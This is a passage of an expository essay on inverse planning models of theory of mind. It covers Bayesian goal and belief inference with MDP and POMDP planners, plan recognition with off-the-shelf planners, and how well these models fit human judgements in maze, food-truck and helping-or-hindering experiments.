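# Inverse planning models of theory of mind, and whether predicting agents requires a planner

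## What would it mean for a predictor to contain a planner?

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. Inverse planning models are a computational account of how people do this. They assume that an observer has some model of how agents plan, and works backwards through it to infer what someone wants and believes from what they do. These models all contain a planning algorithm, and they fit human judgements closely in several laboratory tasks. Whether people, or machines that predict behaviour well, also contain something like a planning algorithm is a separate question.

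Suppose a woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a case like this and offers three explanations. She may be moving erratically towards her destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that an onlooker missed, such as dropping a letter in a mailbox, and be rushing to the next thing. Each explanation implies a prediction. An erratic walker may well turn again, but a woman who has posted her letter has no reason to come back, and if a bus is waiting at the far end of the street, the onlooker can guess where she will be in a minute.

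The woman here is the agent, and the onlooker is the observer, who explains or predicts the agent's actions. "Predictor" means the same as "observer" and suits cases where a machine does the predicting.

### Planners and policies

Suppose that a man walks from his flat to the station every morning. He can cross the river by a bridge, which takes ten minutes, or go round by an underpass, which takes fifteen. A route-finding program has a map showing both routes and the time each stretch takes. Given the station as the goal, it adds up the times for each route and returns the faster one, the bridge. The program is a planner, meaning a procedure that chooses actions by using a model of the environment to work out what different sequences of actions would lead to and how much time or effort they would take. Its model is the map, so if the council closes the bridge and someone deletes it from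 the map, the same procedure returns the underpass, although nobody programmed that choice in.

The man himself may not plan at all. He knows the route by heart: left at the door, straight on at the bakery, over the bridge. He has memorised a policy, which is any rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, however the rule arose. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. At the bakery, the probability of going straight on might be 0.98, with the remaining 0.02 for stopping to buy a roll. Because he learned the rule in advance and does no planning when he follows it, it is a cached policy. If the bridge closes, the policy will still take him to the barrier.

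The route-finder has a policy too, in the sense that anyone could write down what it would do at each corner. So "policy" describes what a system does in each situation, while "planner" and "cached policy" describe how it comes to do it. The planning may also have happened long before the system acts. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on learning from reward, define planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. If someone ran the route-finder from every corner in town, wrote the answers on a card and deleted the program, the card would by that definition hold a policy produced by planning, but it would not contain a planner.

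People seem to choose their own actions in both ways. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that the brain has one system that plans using a model of the world and another, "model-free" system that chooses actions based on how rewarding they have been in the past.

### Three claims about a predictor

A neighbour might try to predict which way the man will walk. If she pictures a map, marks the station as his goal and computes the quickest route, she has an internal planner, meaning a planner that the predictor runs to make its predictions. She need not use the same procedure to find her own way around. She may cycle everywhere by habit but work out the man's route on paper from a table of walking times.

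If she instead uses a single mechanism both to choose her own routes and to compute his, replacing her flat and destination with his, then she has a reused planner. Two copies of one algorithm, one for her walks and one for his, would not count, because damage to either copy would leave the other working.

Alternatively, she may have no map. After a month of watching from the window, she knows that he takes the bridge, so she predicts that he will take it again. Her prediction agrees with the route-finder's every morning that the bridge is open. Her method is a planner approximation, which is any process whose outputs match a planner's over some range of cases without search at the time of prediction.

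A reused planner is an internal planner by definition, but an internal planner need not be a reused one, as the neighbour with her paper table shows. A predictor that runs a planner and reports the result also has outputs that match a planner's, but only trivially, because they are that planner's outputs. They need not match what the agent does. A neighbour who plans with the wrong walking times, for example, may predict the underpass every day and be wrong every day. A predictor whose outputs match a planner's need not have an internal planner, reused or otherwise.

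A predictor can match a perfect noughts and crosses player without containing a planner. The game has only a few thousand positions, so a programmer can have a computer search it to the end once and store the best move for each position in a table. A predictor that looks positions up in this table will forecast the moves of a perfect player (one who breaks ties in the same way) in every position that can occur, without searching. The neighbour's predictions of the man's walk cover a narrower range of cases, but she can widen it by adding entries, such as the underpass when the bridge is closed or a taxi when it rains, and she would still do no planning at the window.

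The case is harder to classify if the neighbour asks herself which way she would go and answers out of habit. She is using her own decision-making to predict someone else's, which sounds like reuse, but she is reusing a cached policy without running a planner.

Psychologists have proposed mechanisms of all these kinds. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, compare three ways an observer could predict what a person will do to reach a known goal. Their example is a friend who is making coffee and needs water for the machine. An observer who relies on a stored link between this step and the usual action will predict a trip to the tap, probably even when the water supply is off. An observer who feeds the friend's goal into her own decision system to work out what she would do herself can instead predict that the friend will use bottled mineral water. So can an observer who reasons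 about which available action would achieve the goal most efficiently.

The stored link approximates a planner accurately as long as the tap runs. An observer could also reuse their own decision system as a planner. The simulation account of theory of mind favours this mechanism, while the theory account holds that people apply knowledge about how minds work. Reasoning about efficiency looks like using an internal planner, which may or may not be the observer's own decision system. Csibra and Gergely grant that this reasoning can hardly be distinguished from simulation when the agent is another human, since asking what one would do oneself is a natural way to find the efficient action. They also suggest that one observer may use all three mechanisms together. To find the goal of a familiar action, stored links could supply a quick guess, which the slower mechanisms then check.

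### The intentional and teleological stances

The idea that people predict one another by assuming rationality is older than any of the computational models. Its best-known form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting what an object will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the object's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the object's makeup and assumes that it works as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

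In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer treats the object as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The observer should attribute to the agent the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer should also start by assuming ideal rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it, such as that a trusted friend was mistaken.

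Dennett applies the intentional stance to a chess computer, which will not take a certain knight because it "knows" that the exchange would end in the loss of a rook, and to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. The strategy works on both, although a chess computer typically searches through lines of play and a thermostat does not. Dennett's later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that the strategy predicts well as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The stance therefore leaves open what is inside the agent. The observer's last step is what Dennett calls "a little practical reasoning", which leads from the attributed beliefs and desires to what the agent ought to do. The claims about internal planners, reused planners and planner approximations are rival descriptions of that step.

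Developmental psychologists found a similar but simpler result in infants. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used the habituation method, in which infants watch one event repeatedly until they lose interest and then see a changed version. Longer looking at the new event suggests that they did not expect it. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed the small circle either making the same jump or going straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. A control group that had watched the circle jump with no obstacle in its way looked about equally long at both events, so the result does not come from a general tendency to look longer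 at jumps.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same pattern at nine months and attribute it to a "teleological stance", in which the infant relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints of the scene through a principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable one available for reaching that goal within those constraints. The jump is the shortest way to the large circle when the rectangle is in place, but the straight line is shortest when the rectangle is absent.

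This explanation requires the infant to consider only the current scene and the future end state, without crediting the circle with a belief about the rectangle or a desire for contact. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants later extend this kind of explanation to include beliefs and desires, which account for actions that the actual situation does not explain, such as pretending or acting on a false belief. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, add that this later, mentalistic stance uses the same principle of rationality. The evidence for the non-mental reading is weaker than the evidence for the expectation itself, and the 1998 paper concedes that the experiments cannot show that infants attribute no mental states. The experiments also do not establish how an infant comes to expect the straight path. She might compare the possible routes or apply a stored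 rule that things with a goal go straight toward it when nothing is in the way.

### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Dennett's recipe goes from beliefs and desires to an action. The onlooker in the street has to infer the beliefs and desires from the action, and Baker and colleagues explain this task by analogy with vision. Computer graphics computes an image from a scene of objects and lights, while vision has to recover the scene from the image, so theorists often describe vision as "inverse graphics". The inverse problem is harder because infinitely many arrangements of objects in space would cast the same flat image on the retina. The visual system copes by making assumptions, for example that light comes from above.

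An action is likewise compatible with many goals. In an example from Csibra and Gergely, someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or just play with it. Observers narrow the possibilities by assuming that agents act efficiently, much as they assume overhead light when interpreting what they see. The analogy is limited because every human observer of actions also plans actions, whereas nobody sees with an organ that also paints scenes. This difference raises the possibility that observers reuse their own planner to interpret actions.

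Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason from data back to causes. It combines two numbers for each hypothesis: the prior, which is how probable the hypothesis was before the observation, and the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. One multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to one. For goals this gives

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

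In an example with invented numbers, the onlooker considers only two explanations of the woman's turn, an errand with a prior of 0.25 and a change of mind with a prior of 0.75. She turned just beside a mailbox. Someone with a letter to post would turn there with probability, say, 0.6. A change of mind could happen anywhere along the street, so the probability that it would produce a turn at that spot is only 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.15 for the errand and 0.075 for the change of mind. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the errand a probability of two thirds, although it began as the less likely explanation.

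The priors in this calculation come from general knowledge about people and streets. The likelihoods have to come from a policy for each goal, which describes what a person with that goal would do here. Baker and colleagues use a planner to get these policies. Some earlier programs for recognising plans were given the probabilities in advance, and others estimated them from large collections of observed actions. The multiplication is the same in every case, but Baker and colleagues favour a planner because it supplies likelihoods for situations in which nobody has yet watched anyone act.

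## How does inverse planning turn a planner into a predictor?

Baker and colleagues developed their model for a simple case. A dot moves through a maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C, and an observer who has seen part of its path judges where it is going. To reproduce that judgement, the model starts by describing the maze as a decision problem. A planner finds the best way to each place, and a rule for choosing actions turns each plan into probabilities of actions. The model then applies Bayes' rule, using those probabilities to infer the goal from the path seen so far.

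### The maze as a decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes a decision problem by specifying the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the transitions (the probability that an action in one state leads to another state), and the rewards or penalties for acting. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

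The maze is a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall in it. A state consists of the agent's position and the layout of the wall and marked places. The agent can stay put or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares that the wall does not block. Steps cost their length, which is 1 for a straight step and √2 (about 1.41) for a diagonal one. Staying put also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. Steps always succeed, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so an agent that minimises its total cost will take the shortest path. The three goals use the same map and differ only in the square where the costs stop.

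MDPs can also describe less predictable tasks. In golf, one of Baker and colleagues' examples, the state includes the ball's position, every shot carries a penalty of 1, and the transitions give the probability that a difficult shot ends up in each place.

### From costs to choices

Given one goal, the planner computes V(s), the lowest total cost of reaching that goal from each square s. Baker and colleagues use dynamic programming, which relies on the fact that the best route from a square is one step followed by the best route from wherever that step leads:

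V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here c(s, a) is the cost of action a in square s, s′ is the square that the action leads to, and V is zero at the goal. When outcomes are uncertain, the average of V over the possible next states replaces V(s′).

The equation defines V in terms of itself, but a computer can solve it by applying it repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration. In a corridor of three squares leading to a goal, for example, V starts at zero everywhere. The first pass gives all three squares a value of 1, because each step adds 1 and the next square's value is still zero. After the second pass, the square beside the goal still has a value of 1, while the other two have a value of 2. The third pass gives 1, 2 and 3, which are the true distances to the goal, and further passes change nothing.

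With V in hand, the cost of starting with a particular action and then continuing as well as possible is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′)

A perfect agent would always take the action with the lowest Q. Real agents do not, so the model uses softmax choice, which makes cheaper actions exponentially more probable:

P(a | s, goal) = exp(−βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(−βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. When the parameter β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the lowest-cost action. When β is 1, each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability relative to the others by about 2.7. In the full model in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), V is the expected cost for an agent that keeps choosing by softmax, so it includes the cost of the agent's later mistakes. The examples below use shortest-route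 costs to keep the arithmetic simple.

Bayes' rule requires P(actions | goal) for every goal, so the planner runs once per goal, or three times in the maze. Each run gives action probabilities for every square, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A longer path therefore requires more multiplication but no more planning. An observer who stores the results has a cached policy for each goal and doesn't need to plan again until the maze changes.

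### Inferring a goal at a fork

Suppose an agent reaches a wall and can go either through a gap in it or around the end. The agent's goal is either A or B. The planner computes the remaining costs, and a softmax choice rule converts them into the probability that the agent goes around.

| Goal | Cost through the gap | Cost around | P(around), β = 1 | P(around), β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
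| B | 6 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

The agent goes around. If both goals have a prior of 0.5, the priors cancel, and with β = 1 the posterior for A is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.018) = 0.976. With β = 0.5 it is 0.839, because an observer who expects the agent to make more mistakes learns less from the same action.

Most of the evidence comes from the second row, because going around is much worse than the gap for an agent that wants B but only slightly better for one that wants A. Had the agent gone through the gap instead, the posterior for B would have been only 0.785 with β = 1, because the gap route to A has a cost just one unit higher than going around. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two costs in each row. It therefore doesn't matter that B is closer than A by its best route, and adding 100 to both of B's costs would leave every probability in the table unchanged.

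Suppose someone bricks up the gap. The planner runs again on the new map and finds only one way past the wall. Going around now has a probability of 1 under both goals, so it isn't evidence for either, and the posterior for A stays at 0.5. Baker and colleagues describe the inference at an open gap as counterfactual, since an agent heading for B would have taken the shortcut if there was one. An observer who had only learned that agents going around usually want A would wrongly favor A when the gap is bricked up.

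### Predicting the next action

To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out what it would do under each goal and averages the answers, weighting each goal by its posterior probability:

P(next action | actions so far) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions so far)

The prediction is a sum over the goals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the way around the wall costs 5 and ends at a junction. From there, reaching A costs 3 if the agent turns left and 5 if it turns right, while reaching B costs 7 to the left and 5 to the right. With β = 1, an agent heading for A turns left with probability 0.881, and one heading for B does so with probability 0.119. An observer who first sees the agent at the junction and considers both goals equally likely predicts a left turn with probability 0.5. An observer who saw it go around the wall assigns probability 0.976 to A and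 0.024 to B, and so predicts a left turn with probability 0.976 × 0.881 + 0.024 × 0.119, or about 0.863.

The stored policies are enough for this prediction because the maze has not changed. In a new maze, the observer keeps the goal probabilities but has to plan a new route to each goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, applied an early version of the model in this way to the experiment in which infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle. In the obstacle condition, the jump was an efficient route, so once the obstacle was removed, the model gave the straight path a much higher probability than the jump. In the control condition, the circle had jumped for no visible reason, and the model's best explanation was a more complex goal of reaching the other object by way of a particular point on the curve. An agent with that goal would keep jumping,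 so the model gave the two paths nearly equal probabilities, in line with the infants' looking times.

The prior over goals determines which explanations are available. In the simplest version of the model, the agent has one fixed goal, and every detour counts as a mistake. A second version allows subgoals, such as stopping at a mailbox on the way somewhere else. A third lets the goal change after each step with a small probability γ. These versions correspond to the three explanations of why the woman turned round in the street.

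The choice of prior can reverse a judgement. Suppose that the agent that went around the wall turns right at the junction, towards B. With a fixed goal, the observer still gives A a probability of 0.846, because going around was strong evidence against B. If the goal can switch between steps with probability 0.25, the observer gives B a probability of 0.724, because the agent has probably changed its mind. Allowing for changes of mind takes no extra planning, since the policies for A and B stay the same. Subgoals do take more planning. Baker and colleagues let a subgoal lie anywhere in the maze, so the planner has to cover routes through more than a hundred possible subgoals.

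Inverse reinforcement learning, a method from computer science, also assumes a rational agent and infers its utility function from its behaviour. Baker and colleagues consider their framework similar, but they limit the hypotheses to goals that people naturally attribute to others, such as reaching an object or passing through a place on the way.

### Agents with incomplete knowledge

The maze model assumes that the agent can see everything, so its beliefs always match the maze. An agent in this model never has to search for anything and never acts on a false belief.

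Baker and others relaxed this assumption in 2017 in a set-up with food trucks. In a simple version, a student can see a Korean truck in the near car park, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck and comes back to the Korean one. The detour would be a mistake if he had known the Lebanese truck was there. If he hadn't known, he was probably hoping for another truck, such as a Mexican one, and he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

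The observer cannot infer his beliefs and his desires separately. Say that the detour costs him 4 whatever he finds, that a Mexican lunch is worth v more to him than a Korean one, and that he thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability p. The detour is worthwhile if p × v is greater than 4. A student with an even chance of finding a lunch worth 10 more should look round the corner, and so should one who is 90% sure of finding a lunch worth 5 more. The observer therefore has to score combinations of goals and beliefs:

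P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

To get the likelihoods, the observer needs a planner for agents who are unsure what state the world is in. The usual formal description of their problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent starts with a belief, meaning a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The planner treats the belief as the state and computes the cost of reaching the goal from that belief.

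*Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) illustrates this with a man searching three drawers for item A, item B or both. He thinks A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 or in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. For B, his probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for drawers 1, 2 and 3. When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item one time in five. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again.

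Opening the same drawer twice can be rational, given the man's beliefs. If he wants A and does not see it in drawer 1, the weight on that drawer falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so drawer 2, at 0.4, becomes the better choice. If he does not see it there either, the weight on drawer 2 falls to 0.08, and drawer 1 is the better choice again. After the same two failures, a man looking for B would have weights of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.3 on drawers 1, 2 and 3, and should try drawer 3. With priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both, the algorithm's posteriors are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. B remains possible partly because the observer may have missed some of the man's actions, such as a look in drawer 3. To allow for missed actions, the algorithm simulates many complete searches for each goal and uses the share that contain the observed actions in the right order as the likelihood.

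Planning with beliefs takes far more computation than planning in the maze. The maze has at most 153 squares, and the planner needs one value for each. A belief can divide probability among the states in infinitely many ways, even if the only uncertainty is which of three trucks is behind a building. The planner also has to account for what the agent might see after each action and what it would do next. With nine actions and three possible observations after each, there are 27 possibilities for one step and about 14 million for five. In 2009, Baker and colleagues called optimal planning in POMDPs computationally intractable and expected to need approximations.

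Small problems are still manageable. Ramírez and Geffner used a planner that simulates runs from the starting belief and updates only the beliefs it reaches. In a kitchen task with 69,120 states and five dishes as goals, the planner took about ten seconds to find the costs for all five.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, infer beliefs with less computation by assuming that the agent knows everything and only the observer is uncertain. In their task, a player wants one of four gems and may need keys, some of them hidden in boxes, to unlock the doors on the way. The observer lists every combination of gem and box contents, plans as if each were true, and lowers the weight of a combination whenever the player does something improbable under it. If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, the observer infers that box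 1 probably has no blue key and that the player knows this. An ordinary planner is enough, although it has to plan for every combination. The shortcut does not work for the student, who had to look round the corner because he did not know what was there.

### An existing planner as a subroutine

Plan recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goals and plans from its actions. Many plan recognition programs compare the observed actions with a supplied library of plans. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a classical planner. A classical planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, each with its conditions, effects and a numerical penalty. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a low total penalty. It assumes that the starting situation is fully known and that the effects of each action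 are certain.

Their 2009 method keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the method rules out C. The method can handle missing observations, but it needs a slightly modified planner. It also assumes a perfectly rational agent, so one wasted step can eliminate every goal.

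A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, removed both restrictions. For each goal G and observed sequence O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost is

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

and the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The likelihood is above one half if including the observed actions saves the agent effort, which makes Δ negative, and below one half if including them takes extra effort. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors, as in the model of Baker and colleagues.

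At the fork, the lowest-cost plan for A that goes around has cost 8 and the lowest-cost plan that does not has cost 9, so Δ is 8 − 9 = −1 and the likelihood is 0.731. For B, Δ is 10 − 6 = 4 and the likelihood is 0.018. These match the earlier numbers because, with only two routes, comparing the best plan on each side is the same as a softmax choice between them.

The planner needs no changes because the program that infers the goal gives it only ordinary planning problems. For each observed action, the program adds one fact to the description of the problem. That fact becomes true once a plan has included the action after all the earlier observed ones in order, so the last fact is true only if the plan includes the whole sequence. For each possible goal, the program runs the planner twice, once to reach the goal with the last fact true and once to reach it with that fact false, so 20 possible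 goals require 40 runs.

Ramírez and Geffner explain why comparing the optimal plan that includes the observations with the optimal plan overall, though simpler, would lose information. Suppose an agent that can move only horizontally and vertically takes a step up. Goal M is straight above it, and goals L and R are above it to the left and right. The step up lies on a shortest route to all three goals, so the simpler comparison cannot distinguish them. But an agent heading for L or R could equally well have moved sideways first. If M is three squares up, an agent heading there would need five moves instead of three to avoid that first step up. With β = 1 and equal priors, M gets a posterior of 0.47, and L and R get 0.27 each.

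The method compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many other plans are equally good. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one includes the observed action. Δ is zero, so the likelihood is 0.5, although an agent choosing at random among the four would take that action only a quarter of the time. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works well when lower-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are either unique or differ in cost.

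Here the internal planner is separate software that other people wrote for choosing actions. If a robot chose its own actions with the same installed planner, it would also be a reused planner.

The likelihoods depend on the costs of the plans the planner finds, so a worse planner can make worse predictions. Ramírez and Geffner compared an optimal planner, which guarantees a lowest-cost plan, with a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds. In a package-delivery task with ten possible goals and half of the agent's actions visible, both planners ranked the true goal among the most likely in every test problem. The optimal planner averaged 813 seconds per problem and the fast one about 5. In another task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With half of the actions visible, the optimal planner again ranked the true word among the most likely every time, but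 the fast planner did so in only 54% of the problems.

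## How closely do the models match people's judgements?

Ramírez and Geffner scored their programs on finding the agent's true goal. A model of how people understand actions should instead give the answers people give, including their doubts and mistakes. Researchers usually test this by showing people some behaviour, running the model on the same behaviour and calculating the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means the answers lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

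### Goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with their maze in 2009. In the first, 16 people watched animations of a dot, which the instructions described as an intelligent alien heading for one of the marked places A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and the participant picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. The 99 animations varied the position of C, the route, the stopping point and whether the wall had a gap. Baker and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one, averaged them across people and compared the averages with the models' probabilities.

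The models M1 (one fixed goal), M2 (a goal that can change) and M3 (a goal with a possible subgoal) use the three goal priors from the previous section. They were tested against a heuristic, H, which assumes that the alien is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. H is M2 with the goal-change parameter γ at its maximum of 1, so the goal can change after every step and earlier steps carry no information about the current goal. H still uses M2's planner to work out which goal the latest step favours. Comparing the two therefore tests whether people combine evidence from the whole path, but not whether they could judge goals without a planner.

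| Task | Participants | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge the goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new path | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Baker and colleagues cross-validated these correlations by testing each model on data they had not used to set its parameters. This prevents a model from scoring higher just because it has more parameters to adjust.

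In the first experiment, H did almost as well as M2 because most of the paths had one obvious interpretation. Their predictions differed when the wall had a gap and the alien's latest steps fitted A and B equally well. If the alien had gone around the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M2's ratings were similar, but H's were about equal for A and B. When the next step went clearly towards B, participants, M2 and H all switched to B, while M1 still favoured A. The evidence that people use the whole path comes mainly from these few animations.

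In the second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at a marked point along the way. Their answers changed with the position of the mark. M1 and M3 matched these judgements poorly because they assign one goal, or one goal with a subgoal, to the whole path, so they gave the same answer wherever the mark was.

In the third experiment, participants saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien to the same place, then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point: a direct one or a detour through a possible subgoal. Participants expected the detour if the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through that spot, but not if its earlier journeys had been direct, even if they had bent to get around a wall. M3 reproduced this pattern, including how quickly people's confidence grew with each journey. M1 always predicted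 the direct path. M2 and H have no natural way to carry a subgoal over to a new journey, and an extended version of them treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes. M3's high correlation with people's ratings in this experiment is based on 32 averaged ratings, four from each of eight conditions.

The best prior therefore depended on the task, which makes it hard to predict judgements in a new one. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants worked out from the animations what kind of goals the aliens had. To see whether this was possible, they calculated how probable each experiment's full set of animations was under each model. The animations were most probable under M2 in the first two experiments and under M3 in the third, and these were also the models that best fitted people's judgements. An ideal observer could therefore have chosen the right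 prior from the aliens' behaviour alone, although the calculation does not show that participants did so.

The best value of β, the reliability parameter in softmax choice, also changed between experiments. It was 2 for M2 in the first experiment, 0.5 for M2 in the second, and 5 for M3 in the third. At the fork in the previous section, if the agent goes around the wall, goal A has a probability of 0.84 when β is 0.5 and more than 0.99 when β is 2. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have expected less reliable aliens in the second experiment because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. In the first experiment, correlations stayed close to the maximum over a fairly wide range of β values around the best one.

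### Agents who do not know everything

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the model for agents with incomplete knowledge, using animations of the student and the food trucks. Sixteen participants watched him pass the Korean truck, look behind the building and come back, then rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find. On average, they judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected a Mexican truck. The model gave the same pattern, although the scene contained no Mexican truck.

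In a second experiment, participants also judged the state of the world, by rating six possible arrangements of food carts. An onlooker who cannot see behind a building can still learn something about what is there by watching a student walk round it. If the student does not come back, there is probably a cart there that he likes better than the one he passed.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. In TrueBelief, the agent always knows where the trucks are. In NoCost, walking takes no effort, so a long detour is no sign of a strong preference. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and converts movement towards or away from each place directly into ratings. Its weights, 10 in the first experiment and 48 in the second, were fitted to participants' answers. Baker and colleagues report that the full model captured the judgements in both experiments and that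 the comparisons showed the value of each of its components. TrueBelief could not have matched judgements about the student, because it cannot represent a false belief. MotionHeuristic was a fairer comparison because it had many weights to fit to the data, though it could only add up a few simple cues.

In an earlier experiment, *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference* (Tauber and Steyvers, 2011) tested whether a belief-based model fits individuals as well as averages. In the study, 28 students watched 128 animations of a triangle that entered a central room, sometimes turned to look into another room, and then moved off. They judged whether the triangle was a cop chasing a robber or a robber avoiding a cop and looking for loot. Most called it a robber if it moved away from another agent that it had clearly seen. The students were less sure if a closed door had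 blocked its view.

Tauber and Steyvers compared four models with different assumptions about what the triangle knew. In the line-of-sight model, the triangle knew where an object was only if it had turned towards the object and no closed door was in the way. Of the three simpler models, one ignored which way the triangle turned, one let it see through doors, and one gave it complete knowledge. They fitted a single parameter to 27 of the 28 students, predicted the remaining student's answers, and repeated this for each student. The line-of-sight model made the best predictions for all 28. This is evidence that people track what an agent has seen. But because the model treats the triangle's move as a single choice between three directions, its success provides little evidence about whether people plan several steps ahead on the agent's behalf.

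### Helping and hindering

Some goals depend on what someone else wants. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the agent moves alone, but Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, put two agents in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these. The large agent could want the flower or the tree for itself, or it could want to help or hinder the small one, and it was able to push both the small agent and a boulder. In the model, a large agent with a social goal receives

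reward = ρ × (small agent's expected reward) − (cost of the large agent's own action)

The large agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if ρ is negative. Moving a boulder, pushing the small agent towards the flower and stepping out of its way can all count as helping, although they look different. To choose among them, the large agent has to predict the small agent's actions by planning for it, so the observer's model of the large agent contains a second planner.

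Twenty adults watched 96 clips from 24 scenarios and chose one of the four goals for the large agent. The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether the large agent was getting closer to the flower. Ullman and colleagues fitted the weights on these cues to participants' average judgements. Overall, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model.

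The two models differed more on individual goals than they did overall. The cue model matched people's judgements better for the flower and tree goals, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for inverse planning. Inverse planning was much better for helping and hindering, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for the cue model. The cue model could usually identify the large agent's goal as social, but it often gave helping and hindering similar probabilities in clips where people were confident of one or the other.

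Ullman and colleagues also fitted the cue model to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one. Its correlation fell to 0.42, and to 0.36 when they swapped the two sets. The cue weights seem to have captured the particular scenes more than helping itself. Ullman and colleagues report no such test for the inverse planning model, which also had some flexibility, because it averaged over reward settings from ranges chosen to fit the clips well.

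People and the model sometimes disagreed. In one scenario, the small agent is already close to the flower when the large agent pushes it one step nearer and then leaves for the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because the small agent would soon have reached the flower anyway, so a helper could have avoided the effort of pushing. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others pursue goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which the model would not predict. By the end of the full videos, though, people and the model agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

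### Effort as evidence of value

The maze models assume that an agent will pay whatever it costs to reach its goal. In everyday life, people also give up, and an onlooker can learn how much they wanted something from what they were willing to do for it. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and others call the reasoning behind such judgements a naive utility calculus. Observers assume that an agent chooses actions to maximise

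utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the action

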